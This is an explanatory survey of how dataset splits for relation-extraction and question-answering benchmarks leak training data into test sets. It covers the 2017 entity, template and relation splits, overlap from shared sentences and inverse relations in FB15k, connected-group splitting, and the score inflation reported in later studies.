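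By 2026 zsRE had become the standard test for making many edits in a row, according to *HoReN* (2026), a paper on one such method. The rephrased questions that the paper describes come from back-translation (a program translates each question into another language and back) rather than from the crowd workers' templates.

*Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (2025) notes that the editing version also contains items that express the same fact, so an edit to one can fix another. This could inflate scores, especially on paraphrases. Keeping only one item per entity reduced the data from 29,086 items to 19,964.

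Splitting one dataset in several ways has also spread to other kinds of questions. *FHIRPath-QA* (2026) covers questions about the health records of 100 patients, which a model answers by writing a database query. Its main split keeps each wording in only one part, but queries and patients can recur across parts. A second split holds out four of the 61 types of query, and a third holds out five that need kinds of record absent from training, such as records of medicines given to a patient. These last two correspond roughly to the template and relation splits of 2017. With only four or five types held out, the choice of types could matter even more than it does with 24 relations.

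## Why no sentence may appear in both training and test

A split of the 2017 dataset can keep a template or a relation out of training and still leave the same sentence in both training and test. Suppose a system trains on "What did Steve Jobs do for a living?" with the sentence "Steve Jobs was an American businessman, inventor, and industrial designer". If it memorises which words to pick out of that sentence, it can answer "What is Steve Jobs's job?" correctly in the test without reading the question. The correct answer then doesn't show whether the system understands the new wording, which is what the test was meant to measure.

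### Models that recite facts

Aharoni and Goldberg (2018), in *Split and Rephrase*, found an extreme case of overlap in a task where a model rewrites a long sentence as several short ones. The training answers contained 99% of the short sentences in the test answers. Simple neural models scored about 76 to 77 on BLEU, which measures how closely the output matches reference answers on a scale from 0 to 100. When given only the name "Alan Shepard", repeated three times, a model wrote that Shepard is dead and was a test pilot, which is true but was not in the input. On the development data, 97% of the sentences a model produced were exact copies of training sentences.

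A second split put each fact triple in only one part of the data, while keeping every relation in training. The same models scored 5 to 7 on this split. Returning the long sentence unchanged scores about 56 under either split, so the new test answers were not obviously harder to match. Sentence overlap probably doesn't account for the whole drop, because the new split also made most test entities and over a third of the test vocabulary new to the models.

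Overlap makes memorisation possible, but it does not always raise the score. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) examines a set of brain scans in which 460 test images also appeared in training. When these were removed, the best model's class-averaged accuracy stayed at 0.950 and the weakest models improved. The duplicated scans may have been harder than the rest, or training may have been too short for the models to memorise individual images. Other scans from the same patients remained in both training and test, so the steady score did not show that the split was sound.

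### Overlap in the 2017 splits

Levy and colleagues point out that their entity split prevents any sentence from appearing in both training and test, but they state no such guarantee for the template and relation splits. Their released files give each example's sentence in the fourth column, so anyone can compare the training and test sentences.

For the template split, the likely overlap depends on how many facts a relation has. Suppose a relation has 10,000 facts with one sentence each, and ten training templates. If the team drew the 1,000 examples for each template independently, a test sentence would have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of also being in training. For a relation with 100,000 facts, the chance would be about 10%.

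A system that has memorised the sentence can use it whatever the wording of the question. Shared sentences therefore raise the scores on both seen and unseen templates and make the gap between them look too small. If the system answers a share m of the test questions from memory, equally well in either wording, then

measured gap = (1 − m) × gap on the other questions

With m = 0.4 and a gap of 10 points on the other questions, the measured gap is only 6 points.

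Overlap could also widen the gap if a system had memorised whole training examples. Some of the test questions that the team reworded with seen templates may have matched a training example exactly, including its sentence, and such a system would do better on those than on the same sentences with an unseen wording.

In *Entity-Enriched Neural Models for Clinical Question Answering*, Rawat, Weng and colleagues (2020) avoided both problems in a template split of questions about hospital patients. They first divided the clinical notes into training, development and test sets. They then divided the templates and discarded every question whose note and template were in different sets, which cut the training set from 198,118 questions to 133,589. On the same test set, a version of BERT adapted to clinical text reached an F1 of 0.823 after training on all the templates and 0.748 after training without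 the test templates. Neither training set contained the test notes, so memorised notes should not have narrowed the gap. The smaller training set may explain part of the gap.

In the relation split, having the same sentence in training and test can raise or lower the score. The sentence about Jobs gives his nationality as well as his occupations, so it could appear in training for one relation and in the test for the other. It can also serve as a negative example, paired with a question it does not answer. The table shows what happens if a system repeats the response it learned for a sentence.

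| Sentence | Response learned in training | Test question asks for | Correct response | Effect of repeating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs's occupations | businessman (occupation) | nationality | American | lowers score |
| Jobs's occupations | businessman (occupation) | alma mater | no answer | lowers score |
| Jobs's occupations | no answer (spouse) | nationality | American | lowers score |
| Jobs's occupations | no answer (spouse) | alma mater | no answer | raises score |
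| A film and its director | the director's name | screenwriter | the same name | raises score |

The director of the film in the last row also wrote it, so distant supervision can assign both relations to a sentence that mentions only the directing.

Real systems memorise less crudely than this, because training often pairs one sentence with several questions that have different answers. This limits the effect, but shared sentences could still raise or lower scores, so a low score on unseen relations could even slightly understate a system's ability. One solution is to keep each sentence in a single split. Chia, Bing and colleagues (2022), in *RelationPrompt*, put every sentence that expresses a held-out relation into the test set, set aside others for development in the same way, and trained on the rest.

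### Splitting by connected groups

A more general method works for any mixture of shared sentences, entities and names:

1. Link every two examples that share a sentence, an entity or a normalised name, meaning a name without its capitals and punctuation.
2. Find the connected groups. Two examples belong to the same group if a chain of links leads from one to the other, even if they share nothing directly.
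3. Starting with the largest group, give each whole group to whichever part of the data is furthest below its target size.
4. Check that no sentence, entity or normalised name appears in more than one part, and stop with an error if one does.

Gupta (2026), in *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem*, uses a version of this for a benchmark built from US government contract records. A system has to decide whether two suppliers belong to the same corporate family. If the pairs were divided at random, a system could memorise a family in training and recognise it in the test, so Gupta keeps each family in a single split. Because a company can be a subsidiary in one listed family and the parent in another, and two families can have the same name, Gupta joins such families before assigning them. The 13,716 true pairs were divided into 8,229 for training, 2,744 for development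 and 2,743 for the test, almost exactly the intended 60/20/20. The program that builds the benchmark then checks the splits for shared families, entities, names and duplicate pairs, and halts if it finds any.

Eight questions are enough to follow the steps by hand.

| | Question | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is Steve Jobs's job? | Steve Jobs was an American businessman, inventor, and industrial designer. |
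| 2 | What is Steve Jobs's alma mater? | Same as question 1 |
| 3 | Which company did Steve Jobs found? | Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak founded Apple in 1976. |
| 4 | Which company did Steve Wozniak found? | Same as question 3 |
| 5 | What is Alan Turing's alma mater? | Alan Turing took a doctorate at Princeton under Alonzo Church. |
| 6 | Whose doctorate did Alonzo Church supervise? | Same as question 5 |
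| 7 | What is ALAN TURING's job? | Turing was an English mathematician. |
| 8 | What rank did Grace Hopper hold? | Grace Hopper retired from the US Navy as a rear admiral. |

Questions 1 to 3 are about Jobs, and question 4 shares a sentence with question 3, so these four form a group. Questions 5 and 6 share a sentence, and questions 5 and 7 contain the same name with different capitalisation, so 5 to 7 form another group. Question 8 is on its own. To split the questions evenly, we put the group of four in the training set, and the group of three and question 8 in the test set.

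### Chains that join nearly everything

Suppose the developer also wants to hold out relations, and so links questions that ask about the same relation. Questions 2 and 5 both ask for an alma mater, which joins the two larger groups into one containing seven of the eight questions. The questions about Wozniak's company and Church's student have nothing in common, but the chain 4–3–2–5–6 connects them. The only split left separates question 8 from the other seven.

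This also happens in real collections of text. In *A Symmetric Layer-Union Audit of Component Collapse in Hierarchical Procedural Corpora*, Zheng and Xu (2026) linked passages that were near copies, then passages from the same document, and then used both kinds of link together. The table gives the share of all passages that fall in the largest linked group for three of their six collections.

| Collection | Near copies linked | Same document linked | Both linked |
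|---|---|---|---|
| Doc2Dial (government services) | 1.31% | 1.56% | 98.80% |
| MyFixit (repair guides) | 0.17% | 0.06% | 41.64% |
| WIQA (descriptions of processes) | 0.20% | 0.39% | 1.49% |

Doc2Dial could have been split if only one kind of link were present, but the two together join almost all of it into one group. WIQA has few near copies in different documents, so its groups stay small. It's hard to guess which case a dataset will fall into, but finding the largest group before choosing a split takes little work.

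When one group is too large, the developer can choose the test set first and delete the training examples that overlap with it. To hold out the alma mater relation in the eight questions, the developer puts questions 2 and 5 in the test set and deletes questions 1 and 6, which share sentences with them. This leaves questions 3, 4, 7 and 8 for training. Jobs and Turing still appear in the training data, which a relation split allows.

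### Refnd and the cost of a clean split

*Refnd* (Lavertu, Côté and colleagues, 2026) automates a similar approach. The software links examples that are more similar than a chosen threshold. It can then split a large group of linked examples into smaller clusters whose members have many links to each other and few to the rest. Some links still cross between training and test, so the software deletes every training example linked to a test example.

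They tried it on peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. The task was to predict how much of a peptide it takes to stop the bacterium *E. coli* from growing. Many of the peptides are slight variations of others. The table shows the correlation between predicted and measured values, averaged over ten runs, for a linear model and a small neural network. MMseqs2 is an older tool that also keeps clusters of similar sequences together but misses some similar pairs.

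| Split | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.599 | 0.664 |
| MMseqs2 | 0.553 | 0.575 |
| Refnd | 0.516 | 0.505 |

The neural network did clearly better than the linear model on the random split, but slightly worse with Refnd. A developer choosing between them on a random split would have picked the network for an advantage that disappears on unfamiliar peptides.

Refnd's deletions left about 8,870 of the 11,059 peptides on average. Lavertu and colleagues cut the training sets of the other two splits to the same size, so less training data does not explain the lower scores. The test peptides differed between splits, and some may have been harder, but the random split gives further evidence that similarity matters. In one random split, the network's correlation was 0.729 on the 1,494 test peptides that were at least 80% identical to a training peptide, and 0.498 on the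 231 that were at most 50% identical to any. The second figure is close to the network's score with Refnd.

This inflation may not be the same size for questions about sentences, which are less often slight variations of one another.

### Near copies and aliases

An exact comparison of sentences misses copies with small changes. Zheng and Xu put all text in lower case and replace punctuation with spaces, so a missing comma makes no difference. They then list every run of three consecutive words in each passage, and link two passages if the runs they share make up at least 85% of the distinct runs in the two combined.

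The sentence about Jobs has ten words and therefore eight three-word runs. Dropping "Steve" from the start leaves seven runs, all shared with the original, so the overlap is 7 ÷ 8, or 88%, and the rule links the two versions. Changing "businessman" to "entrepreneur" instead replaces three runs, so the two versions share five of 11 different runs, or 45%, and the rule misses the copy. With one word changed in the middle, a sentence needs at least 39 words to reach the 85% threshold. A rule for single sentences therefore needs a lower threshold than one for long passages.

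But a lower threshold also creates longer chains. *Scoring, Not Learning* (2026) found this with photographs of shop products, where the largest group grew from 131 images to 617 when the matching rule allowed six bits of difference between images instead of two. Ignoring copies would have been worse, because dividing the photographs by file name left 60.5% of the test images with an identical twin in training, and a model got 43.8% of those right, against 28.7% of the others. A missed copy can leak test data into training, which is a more serious error than losing some data by wrongly joining two different photographs.

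Near copies can matter in the entity split too. Wikipedia articles about two neighbouring villages may use the same sentence with only the name changed. Whether to keep both articles on the same side of the split depends on what the test is meant to measure. A system that will read many more such articles should arguably get credit for handling a familiar sentence pattern, but a test of general reading ability should keep them together.

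Names raise a similar problem. Removing capitals and punctuation is enough to match "ALAN TURING" with "Alan Turing", and *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) goes a little further by treating "leg" and "legs" as one word when it divides the vocabulary. Neither method would match "Mark Twain" with "Samuel Clemens". In 23.5% of the true pairs in Gupta's data, the two names have no distinctive word in common, as with Heico and its subsidiary Blue Aerospace. Seven search methods, including by address and by similarity of meaning, together found only 6.8% of these pairs. A parent and its subsidiary are different companies rather than two names for one, but spelling can also fail to reveal aliases. A developer should link examples by a database identifier, such as a Wikidata item ID, wherever one exists.

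### Leaks that checks miss

Automatic checks need to run on the final files, because later changes can undo a clean split. *Distantly Supervised Relation Extraction with Sentence Reconstruction and Knowledge Base Priors* (2021) describes this happening to NYT10, a relation-extraction dataset. Researchers merged two sets of its data to get more training examples, and about 27.5% of the test examples then shared entity pairs with the training data. A corrected version followed, but some researchers kept using the old one.

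A check also detects only the kind of overlap it tests for. In *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?*, Grynets, Babenko and colleagues (2026) tested a language-model agent that converts database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL and keeps a memory of earlier conversions. They confirmed that no Oracle source and no source-answer pair appeared in both training and test. But several sources could have the same reference answer, and 72% of the test items had a reference answer that also appeared in training.

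Some test answers also appeared in training, and a program with no language model could exploit this by finding the most similar training source and copying its answer. It scored 0.222, while the best language-model system scored 0.163. The score measures agreement with a related example from the documentation, not whether the code works. Memory appeared to raise the agent's score by 0.015, but the gain was only 0.002 on test items whose answers were not in training. After Grynets and colleagues kept pairs with the same reference answer together, the copying program fell to 0.119, below the 0.149 of the language model without memory. They could not also keep whole sections of the documentation together, because that would have put 96% of the pairs in one group.

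A similar program would be an easy way to test a reading dataset. It would ignore the question, find the training sentence most like the test sentence, and return the answer that went with it. If it did well, the developer would know to look for shared or nearly shared sentences before trusting any other score.

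## 2017: What the three splits found

Levy and colleagues trained the same reading model on each of the three splits. Its F1, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 89.4 on unseen entities, 83.1 on unseen templates and 39.6 on unseen relations. Broadly, the model found new relations much harder than new names or wordings. Only the template test directly measured the gap between seen and unseen items.

### The systems

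The model was a version of BiDAF, a neural network for reading tasks. For every word in the sentence, it computes one score for the answer starting there and another for the answer ending there. It then picks the stretch of words with the highest total. The original BiDAF always returns something, so Levy and colleagues added an option to return nothing, with a score b that the network learns in training. The system answers with words i to j only if

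start score of i + end score of j > 2b

Suppose b is 2, so the threshold is 4. For "What is Steve Jobs's job?", the word "businessman" might get scores of 4 and 3, which total 7, so the system returns it. For "What is Steve Jobs's alma mater?", every stretch of the same sentence might total 3 or less, so the system returns nothing. The threshold is the same for every question, including those about relations that were not in training. If unfamiliar questions produce lower scores, the system will more often return nothing, and its recall will fall.

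Levy and colleagues compared five versions, which differ in how they ask for the fact:

- **Relation code:** an arbitrary label, such as R17, instead of a question.
- **Relation name:** the words "educated at" instead of a question.
- **One template:** questions, but with only one wording per relation in training.
- **Many templates:** questions with all the available training wordings.
- **Three questions combined:** the many-template system answers three wordings of each test question, and the answer with the highest total confidence wins.

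They also ran three outside baselines. The simplest picks a random named entity that appears in the sentence but not in the question. The second is a neural network from the WikiReading work that labels each word as part of the answer or not. The third is a standard relation extractor that Makoto Miwa and Mohit Bansal published in 2016. The table gives the 2017 F1 scores.

| System | Unseen entities | Unseen relations |
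|---|---|---|
| Random named entity | 14.9 | 12.2 |
| Word labeller | 62.4 | 8.0 |
| Miwa and Bansal's extractor | 72.9 | 0 |
| Relation code | 90.3 | 4.3 |
| Relation name | 89.6 | 33.4 |
| One template | 75.8 | 33.9 |
| Many templates | 89.4 | 39.6 |
| Three questions combined | 89.8 | 41.1 |

### Unseen entities

The relation code did best on unseen entities, but only by about a point. Every relation in this test also appears in training, so the system can learn what a code such as R17 stands for from thousands of examples, and a well-worded question adds nothing. The entity split is therefore a weak test of whether a system understands questions.

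If the test had used the same single wording for each relation, that wording would have worked like a code for the relation, and the one-template system should have scored about 90 rather than 75.8. The test questions must have included wordings that this system had not trained on. Unfamiliar wording therefore explains its 14-point deficit against the many-template system, even though the deficit appears in the results for unseen entities.

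Levy and colleagues examined 50 of the many-template system's mistakes on this split. They attributed 36% to errors in the data, mostly facts missing from Wikidata, and 42% to answers with slightly wrong boundaries, such as "8 February 1985" where the database had "1985". Only 18%, or nine mistakes, were purely the system's fault. They concluded that the system was close to the highest score the data allow, which they estimated at slightly above 90. This fits a later result in *X-WikiRE* (2019), where Abdou, Sas and colleagues scored 92.6 on the same split using a reading model with a better way of detecting missing answers.

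Nine out of 50 is a small count. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) compared ways of calculating a margin of error for small samples and found that the usual formula tends to give margins that are too narrow. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one instead. Here, the 95% Wilson interval for the system's own errors runs from about 10% to 31% of its mistakes. Even at the upper end they are a minority, so the conclusion about the ceiling still holds.

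A near-perfect score on the entity split is still weak evidence of performance on other text, because the split keeps the source of the sentences and the labelling method the same. Arzt, Hanbury and colleagues (2025) changed both in *Relation Extraction or Pattern Matching?*. They fine-tuned the language model LLaMA 3.1 8B to recognise biographical relations in a dataset of New York Times articles. It reached an F1 of 87 on test data from that dataset, but only 45 on the same six relations in another dataset of news and web text. Part of this drop comes from poor labels. Some of the New York Times labels record facts that the sentence does not mention, such as a person's nationality, and training on them teaches a model to guess.

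Nor does the entity split check that the system uses the name in the question, as the mismatched sentences of Mitchell and Riedel showed.

### Seen and unseen templates

In the template test, Levy and colleagues scored the many-template system on the same facts and sentences in both held-out and training wordings.

| Wording | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | 86.7 | 86.5 | 86.6 |
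| Unseen | 84.4 | 81.9 | 83.1 |

The gap is 3.5 points. Recall fell about twice as much as precision, so the gap is partly due to the system more often returning nothing when the wording was unfamiliar.

This comparison is paired, so a harder set of facts cannot explain the gap. Pairing also reduces noise, since two scores on the same questions tend to rise and fall together. Wang (2025) calculates in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that, on a programming test with 164 problems, two language models must typically differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant without pairing, and by about 8 points with it.

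Even with pairing, one wording may be clearer than the other. The ten folds largely balance this out, because a template that is unseen in one fold is usually a training template in the others. The folds also test many templates, with 94 new wordings in each fold, one per relation. If the effect of a new wording had a standard deviation of 15 points across templates, the standard error would be 1.5 points for one fold (15 ÷ √94) and, if few templates were tested twice, about 0.5 for ten folds. A gap of 3.5 points would then be well beyond chance, though sentences shared between training and test may have made it look smaller than it is.

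The result applies to a system trained on about ten wordings for each relation. The system trained on one template per relation lost about four times as much, though this was not a paired test. A developer who can write only one question per relation should expect a loss closer to the larger one.

### Unseen relations

On unseen relations, the many-template system had a precision of 43.6 and a recall of 36.5. Every system in the table did worse here than on unseen entities.

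All the versions were tested on the same held-out relations, so the differences between their scores are more informative than the scores themselves. With one question template per relation in training, using a question scored 33.9, barely better than using the relation's name (33.4). Training on many wordings added almost 6 points, and combining three questions at test time added another 1.5. Most of the benefit of using questions therefore came from variety in training. A system trained on only one question per relation can treat that question as an arbitrary label, whereas training on ten different questions with the same answer encourages it to learn what the wordings have in common.

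The random-entity baseline is a check on the difficulty of the test sets. It always answers, and about half of the questions have no answer in their sentence. If it finds the right answer to a share g of the answerable questions, its recall is g and its precision is about g ÷ 2, which gives

F1 = 2 × g × (g ÷ 2) ÷ (g + g ÷ 2) = 2g ÷ 3

The random-name baseline found 22% of the answers on unseen entities and 18% on unseen relations, with F1 scores of 14.9 and 12.2. A lucky guess was only a little less likely in the relation test, which cannot account for the main system's 50-point drop. However, the baseline measures only how often a random name is correct, so it would not show whether one set of sentences was much harder to understand than the other.

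The relation-code system is a check on the split itself. It cannot interpret a code that was not in training, so it should fail on unseen relations, and its score did fall from 90.3 to 4.3. Had it scored 30, Levy and colleagues would have had to conclude that the answer can mostly be found from the sentence alone, or that the system had memorised some of the sentences in training. The many-template system's 39.6 would then have been much less impressive.

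The code system's F1 of 4.3 is lower than a random guesser's because the system left most questions unanswered. Its recall was 2.5 and its precision about 19, compared with 18 and 9 for the guesser, so the answers it did give were right about twice as often. With 6,000 answerable questions per fold, these figures imply that it answered only about 800 of 12,000 questions, or one in 15. The learned threshold made it return nothing for the rest. If Levy and colleagues had forced it to answer every question, its F1 might have been considerably higher. The 35-point gap between the code system and the many-template system is therefore an overestimate of what reading the question contributes.

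### Why 89.4 minus 39.6 is not the cost of a new relation

Neither the entity test nor the relation test has a matching score on seen items. Their results differ by 49.8 points, but this gap reflects several other differences as well as the effect of new relations.

The mix of relations probably matters most, since common relations weigh more in the entity test than in the relation test. Suppose a system trained on every relation got 95% right on common ones and 70% on rare ones. It would score 90% on a test with 80% common relations and 75% on a test with 20% common relations, a 15-point difference even though neither test contains anything new.

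The template test offers a better comparison, because it also has the same number of questions for each relation. With seen wordings, the system scored 86.6 there, which is 47 points above its score on unseen relations. This comparison has two weaknesses of its own:

1. The template test covers only 94 of the 120 relations, and the missing 26 may be harder. In the worst case, a fully trained system would score zero on all of them. Its average over 120 relations would then be about 68 (94 × 86.6 ÷ 120), still 28 points above 39.6. This is a rough calculation, since F1 scores do not average exactly.
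2. The facts in the template test also appear in training, so memory may have raised the score. But the system did equally well on unseen entities, where the tested facts were not in training, so memory was probably not the main reason.

A new relation therefore lowered this system's score a lot, most likely by 30 to 50 points. To measure the drop properly, Levy and colleagues would have had to train a second system with the test relations in its training data and score both systems on the same questions.

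Abdou and colleagues later came close to doing this. They built a similar dataset in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, with translated templates. They first held out relations and trained a separate system for each language. Then they trained one system on all five languages together, so a relation held out in English could still appear in the Spanish or French training data.

| Test language | Relation unseen (F1) | Relation possibly seen in another language (F1) |
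|---|---|---|
| English | 32.8 | 52.0 |
| Spanish | 34.5 | 67.6 |
| Italian | 35.6 | 61.1 |
| French | 31.8 | 53.1 |
| German | 30.8 | 32.0 |

The score rose by 19 to 33 points in four languages. These gains could underestimate how much novelty lowers the score, because an example in another language probably helps less than one in the same language. They could also overestimate it, because the combined system had other advantages from training on five languages. The German score hardly improved, and it isn't clear why.

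The difference between the entity and relation scores also depends on the model. With the better model that Abdou and colleagues tried on the 2017 data, the entity score rose by 3 points and the relation score by 10, to 49.9. The difference shrank from 50 points to 43, although the relations were still absent from the training data.

### Answer types

Levy and colleagues examined 100 examples from the relation test by hand to see how the system could answer questions about a relation it had never trained on. The sentence contained an answer in 60 of them. For each of these, they decided which clue a reader would need most, counting a half for each if two were equally important. The type of answer accounted for 58% of the total and the wording of the relation for 42%.

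The sentence for "When was The Snow Hawk released?" describes The Snow Hawk as a 1925 film. It has no word for releasing, but the answer must be a time, and 1925 is the only one given. In the sentence for "Who started the Furstenberg China Factory?", Johann Georg founded the factory, so the reader has to connect "started" with "founded".

A system can learn about answer types from other relations. Suppose it trains on "Where was x born?" and "Where is x buried?", and is tested on "Where did x study?". It has learned that "where" questions are answered with a place. In "Steve Jobs briefly attended Reed College", only Reed College resembles a place, so the system answers correctly without having to connect "attended" with studying. "Steve Jobs was born in San Francisco and attended Reed College" contains two candidates, and the system may well choose San Francisco.

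Levy and colleagues found that their system was much better with clues to the answer's type that recur across relations, such as "when", than with clues specific to one relation. "Alma mater" would be specific to one relation, since a system is unlikely to learn from questions about jobs and birthplaces that the phrase calls for a school as the answer. The researchers concluded that the system handled new relations mainly by recognising common answer types and by matching paraphrases, an ability they thought probably came from word vectors pretrained on a large body of text.

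A system could reach an F1 of about 40 on unseen relations by matching answer types alone, so such a score is not by itself evidence that a system understands the relations. In the sample, 14 of the 40 sentences without an answer (35%) contained a phrase of the right type. Suppose a system always returns a phrase of the right type if there is one, and every answerable sentence contains two such phrases, so that it picks the correct one half of the time. For every 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions, it would give 135 answers, 50 of them correct. Its precision would be 37%, its recall 50% and its F1 43, which is higher than the real system's 39.6. If 60% of the answerable sentences had only one phrase of the right type and the rest had two, its F1 would be 68.

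The hand-checked examples suggest that the real system used more than the type. When a sentence had no answer but contained a phrase of the right type, the imaginary system would always return the phrase, but the real one did so in only two of 14 cases. It also wrongly returned an answer for one of the 26 sentences without such a phrase. Its precision and recall imply about 5,000 answers per fold. If it answered 3 in 40 of the 6,000 unanswerable questions, about 4,550 of its answers went to the 6,000 answerable ones. So it returned an answer for about three quarters of the answerable questions but only a seventh of the unanswerable ones with a phrase of the right type, and something in the wording must have helped it tell them apart.

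By the same figures, about 2,400 of its roughly 2,800 wrong answers per fold would have been wrong phrases from sentences that contained the right one, rather than failures to say "none".

### What the small samples allow

The interval for 35 out of 60 is about 46% to 70%, so the sample does not establish that type clues are more common than relation clues in the test as a whole, though it shows that both are common. The percentages measure how often a reader can find each kind of clue in the questions and don't show which clues the system used.

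For the 14 tempting sentences, the interval for the error rate is about 4% to 40%, and for the other 26 it is about 1% to 19%. The intervals overlap, so tempting sentences may or may not have been harder for the system. But even 40% is well below the share of answerable questions that it answered, so there is reasonably good evidence that it used more than answer types. In Levy and colleagues' sample, 65% of the unanswerable questions were easy, a figure that later work on SQuAD 2.0 repeated. This figure also comes from just 40 examples, so the true share could be anywhere from 50% to 78%.

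These intervals apply only to simple proportions. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods for F1 scores, which are not averages over questions.

### The same shortcut in other systems

Rosenman, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Exposing Shallow Heuristics of Relation Extraction Models with Challenge Data*, tested for a shortcut that combines the two clues. A system using it checks that the sentence mentions the relation and that the candidate has the right type, but not that the two belong together. It gets "Steve Jobs was born in California in 1955" right. But if a sentence says that Ed, the son of John, was born in 1561, the system will also accept 1561 as John's year of birth.

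They collected 3,000 Wikipedia sentences in which such mistakes were likely and tested four relation classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of relations. They also tested three question-answering models trained only on SQuAD 2.0. The table shows accuracy for two of the classifiers and one of the question-answering models.

| Model | Relation holds | Relation does not hold |
|---|---|---|
| SpanBERT, relation classifier | 89.7% | 42.5% |
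| RoBERTa, relation classifier | 82.9% | 65.3% |
| SpanBERT, question answering | 71.5% | 78.7% |

The first row exaggerates the problem, because Rosenman and colleagues used that type of classifier to find suspicious sentences. The RoBERTa classifier was not used to select sentences, but it still did much worse when the relation did not hold. The question-answering model did not show this pattern, although its F1 on the ordinary test set was only 59.1, against about 71 for the classifiers.

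Asking a question does not prevent the shortcut, since the 2017 model was also given questions and still answered without regard to whose occupation the sentence gave. The training data probably matter more, since SQuAD's longer texts contain more wrong candidate answers. When Rosenman and colleagues added half of their difficult examples to the training data, the SpanBERT classifier's accuracy rose from 41.6% to 83.4% on the remaining difficult examples where the relation did not hold.

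### Later scores on unseen relations

Training on SQuAD, a general collection of questions, also helped with the 2017 relation split. Mitchell and Riedel trained the 2017 model on SQuAD alone, with some paragraphs altered to remove the answer, and it scored 43 on the unseen relations. It scored 39 in their rerun with the original training data, 840,000 examples made for the task.

By 2023, Najafi and Fyshe had reached 58.9 on the same ten folds. They trained a small version of the language model T5 on 337,768 questions from five other datasets, and then on the 2017 data. Before training on the 2017 data, the model scored 43.6 with proper questions but only 2.3 with the entity and the relation's name instead. Afterwards it scored 53.6 with the entity and name, almost as high as with proper questions, so the 2017 training had mostly taught it to cope with an unfamiliar format.

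The held-out relations were still absent from the 2017 training data in all these experiments. But people who write questions about Wikipedia paragraphs often ask where someone was born or who founded a company, so training on SQuAD probably exposes a model to many of the "unseen" relations.

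## 2018 to 2026: When a held-out relation or wording is really new

A relation split puts different relation labels in the training and test sets, but two labels can stand for the same relation. For example, (Steve Jobs, parent_of, Lisa Brennan-Jobs) and (Lisa Brennan-Jobs, child_of, Steve Jobs) record the same fact. Parent_of and child_of are inverse relations because swapping the two entities turns one into the other. Occupation and profession would be duplicate relations because they link the same pairs of entities in the same order. If parent_of is in the training set and child_of is in the test set, little about the test relation is new except its label.

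A random split can easily put the inverse of a test relation in training. In each fold, the 2017 relation split puts 84 of its 120 relations in training. If a test relation has an inverse among the other 119, the chance that the inverse is in training is 84 ÷ 119, or 71%. Question templates have the same problem, since "What is Steve Jobs's job?" and "What is the job of Steve Jobs?" count as two templates, so one can be in training and the other in the test set.

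### Inverse relations in FB15k

The clearest case comes from link prediction, which uses fact triples rather than sentences. The system trains on a large set of triples, then gets a triple with one entity missing and ranks every entity in the database as a possible answer. A common benchmark was FB15k, which Antoine Bordes and colleagues built in 2013 from Freebase, a public database similar to Wikidata. FB15k has 1,345 relations, and its test set holds out individual facts rather than whole relations.

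In 2015, Toutanova and Chen found in *Observed versus latent features for knowledge base and text inference* that the training data already directly linked the two entities in 80.9% of FB15k test facts. They built a simple model that uses only such links. It can learn, for example, that if people_of_nationality links France to a person, that person's nationality is probably France. The table compares this model with models that learn a vector for each entity and relation. Each correct answer scores 100 if ranked first, 50 if second, 33 if third and so on, and the rank score is the average.

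| System | Rank score | Answer in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Direct links only | 77.9 | 80.4% |
| DistMult (learned vectors) | 55.5 | 79.7% |
| TransE (learned vectors) | 32.0 | 53.9% |
| How often each entity fills the slot | 21.6 | 32.4% |

The links-only model put the answer in its top ten for 80.4% of the questions. This is almost exactly the share of test facts with a link in training, so the model probably succeeded on nearly all of those facts and hardly any others.

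Most of these links are inverses. *Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (2020) reports that about 70% of FB15k test facts have their exact reverse in training. In WN18, a similar benchmark made from WordNet, 14 of the 18 relations form seven inverse pairs, and 4,658 of the 5,000 test facts have their reverse in training. *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2017) gives the inverse share for FB15k as 81%, but that figure counts any direct link. About ten points of it come from duplicates and from relations that tend to go together, such as living and working in the same city.

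*Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings* also describes a program that measures how well a system can score using only inverse relations. It first looks for pairs of relations whose triples often contain the same two entities in opposite order. Given a test fact such as (feline, hyponym, cat), it looks for (cat, hypernym, feline) outside the test set. If it finds a match, it ranks that answer at or near the top, and otherwise it picks a rank at random. A system that does no better than this program may have learned only which relations are inverses.

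*Graph Collaborative Attention Network for Link Prediction in Knowledge Graphs* (2025) summarises how Toutanova and Chen repaired the benchmark in two steps. They took the 401 most frequent relations and removed duplicates and inverses, which left 237. They then ensured that no pair of entities linked in training was also linked in the development or test data. The result, FB15k-237, keeps 18% of the relation labels but 56% of the training facts. On the repaired data the ranking reversed, and the learned vectors did much better than the links-only model.

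The second step arguably removes too much. If someone lives in a city, it is legitimate to guess that they also work there, and a real database contains many pairs linked in both ways. FB15k-237 therefore measures how well a system predicts links between entities with no known connection, which is harder than the average case.

### Redundant labels in merged databases

Merging databases often produces duplicate relations. Madeddu, De Carlo and colleagues (2025), in *VITAGRAPH*, cleaned a collection of facts about drugs, genes and diseases from six sources. The collection has 5.9 million triples and 107 relation labels, many of them synonyms or alternative codes for the same kind of interaction.

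They split the facts at random into training and test sets, then looked for test facts that also appeared in training with the entities swapped, under a synonymous label, or under a second identifier for the same drug or gene. They measured 65.5% leakage for interactions between proteins, 18.7% for links between drugs and genes, and none for side effects, because all of the side-effect facts came from one database.

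It is unclear how much this raised scores. Madeddu and colleagues trained two models on the original and the cleaned data. The table shows the chance that each model ranks a true link above a false one.

| Task | Leakage | CompGCN, original → cleaned | R-GCN, original → cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein interactions | 65.5% | 0.924 → 0.859 | 0.885 → 0.893 |
| Drug–gene links | 18.7% | 0.904 → 0.827 | 0.914 → 0.928 |
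| Side effects | none | 0.870 → 0.865 | 0.881 → 0.899 |

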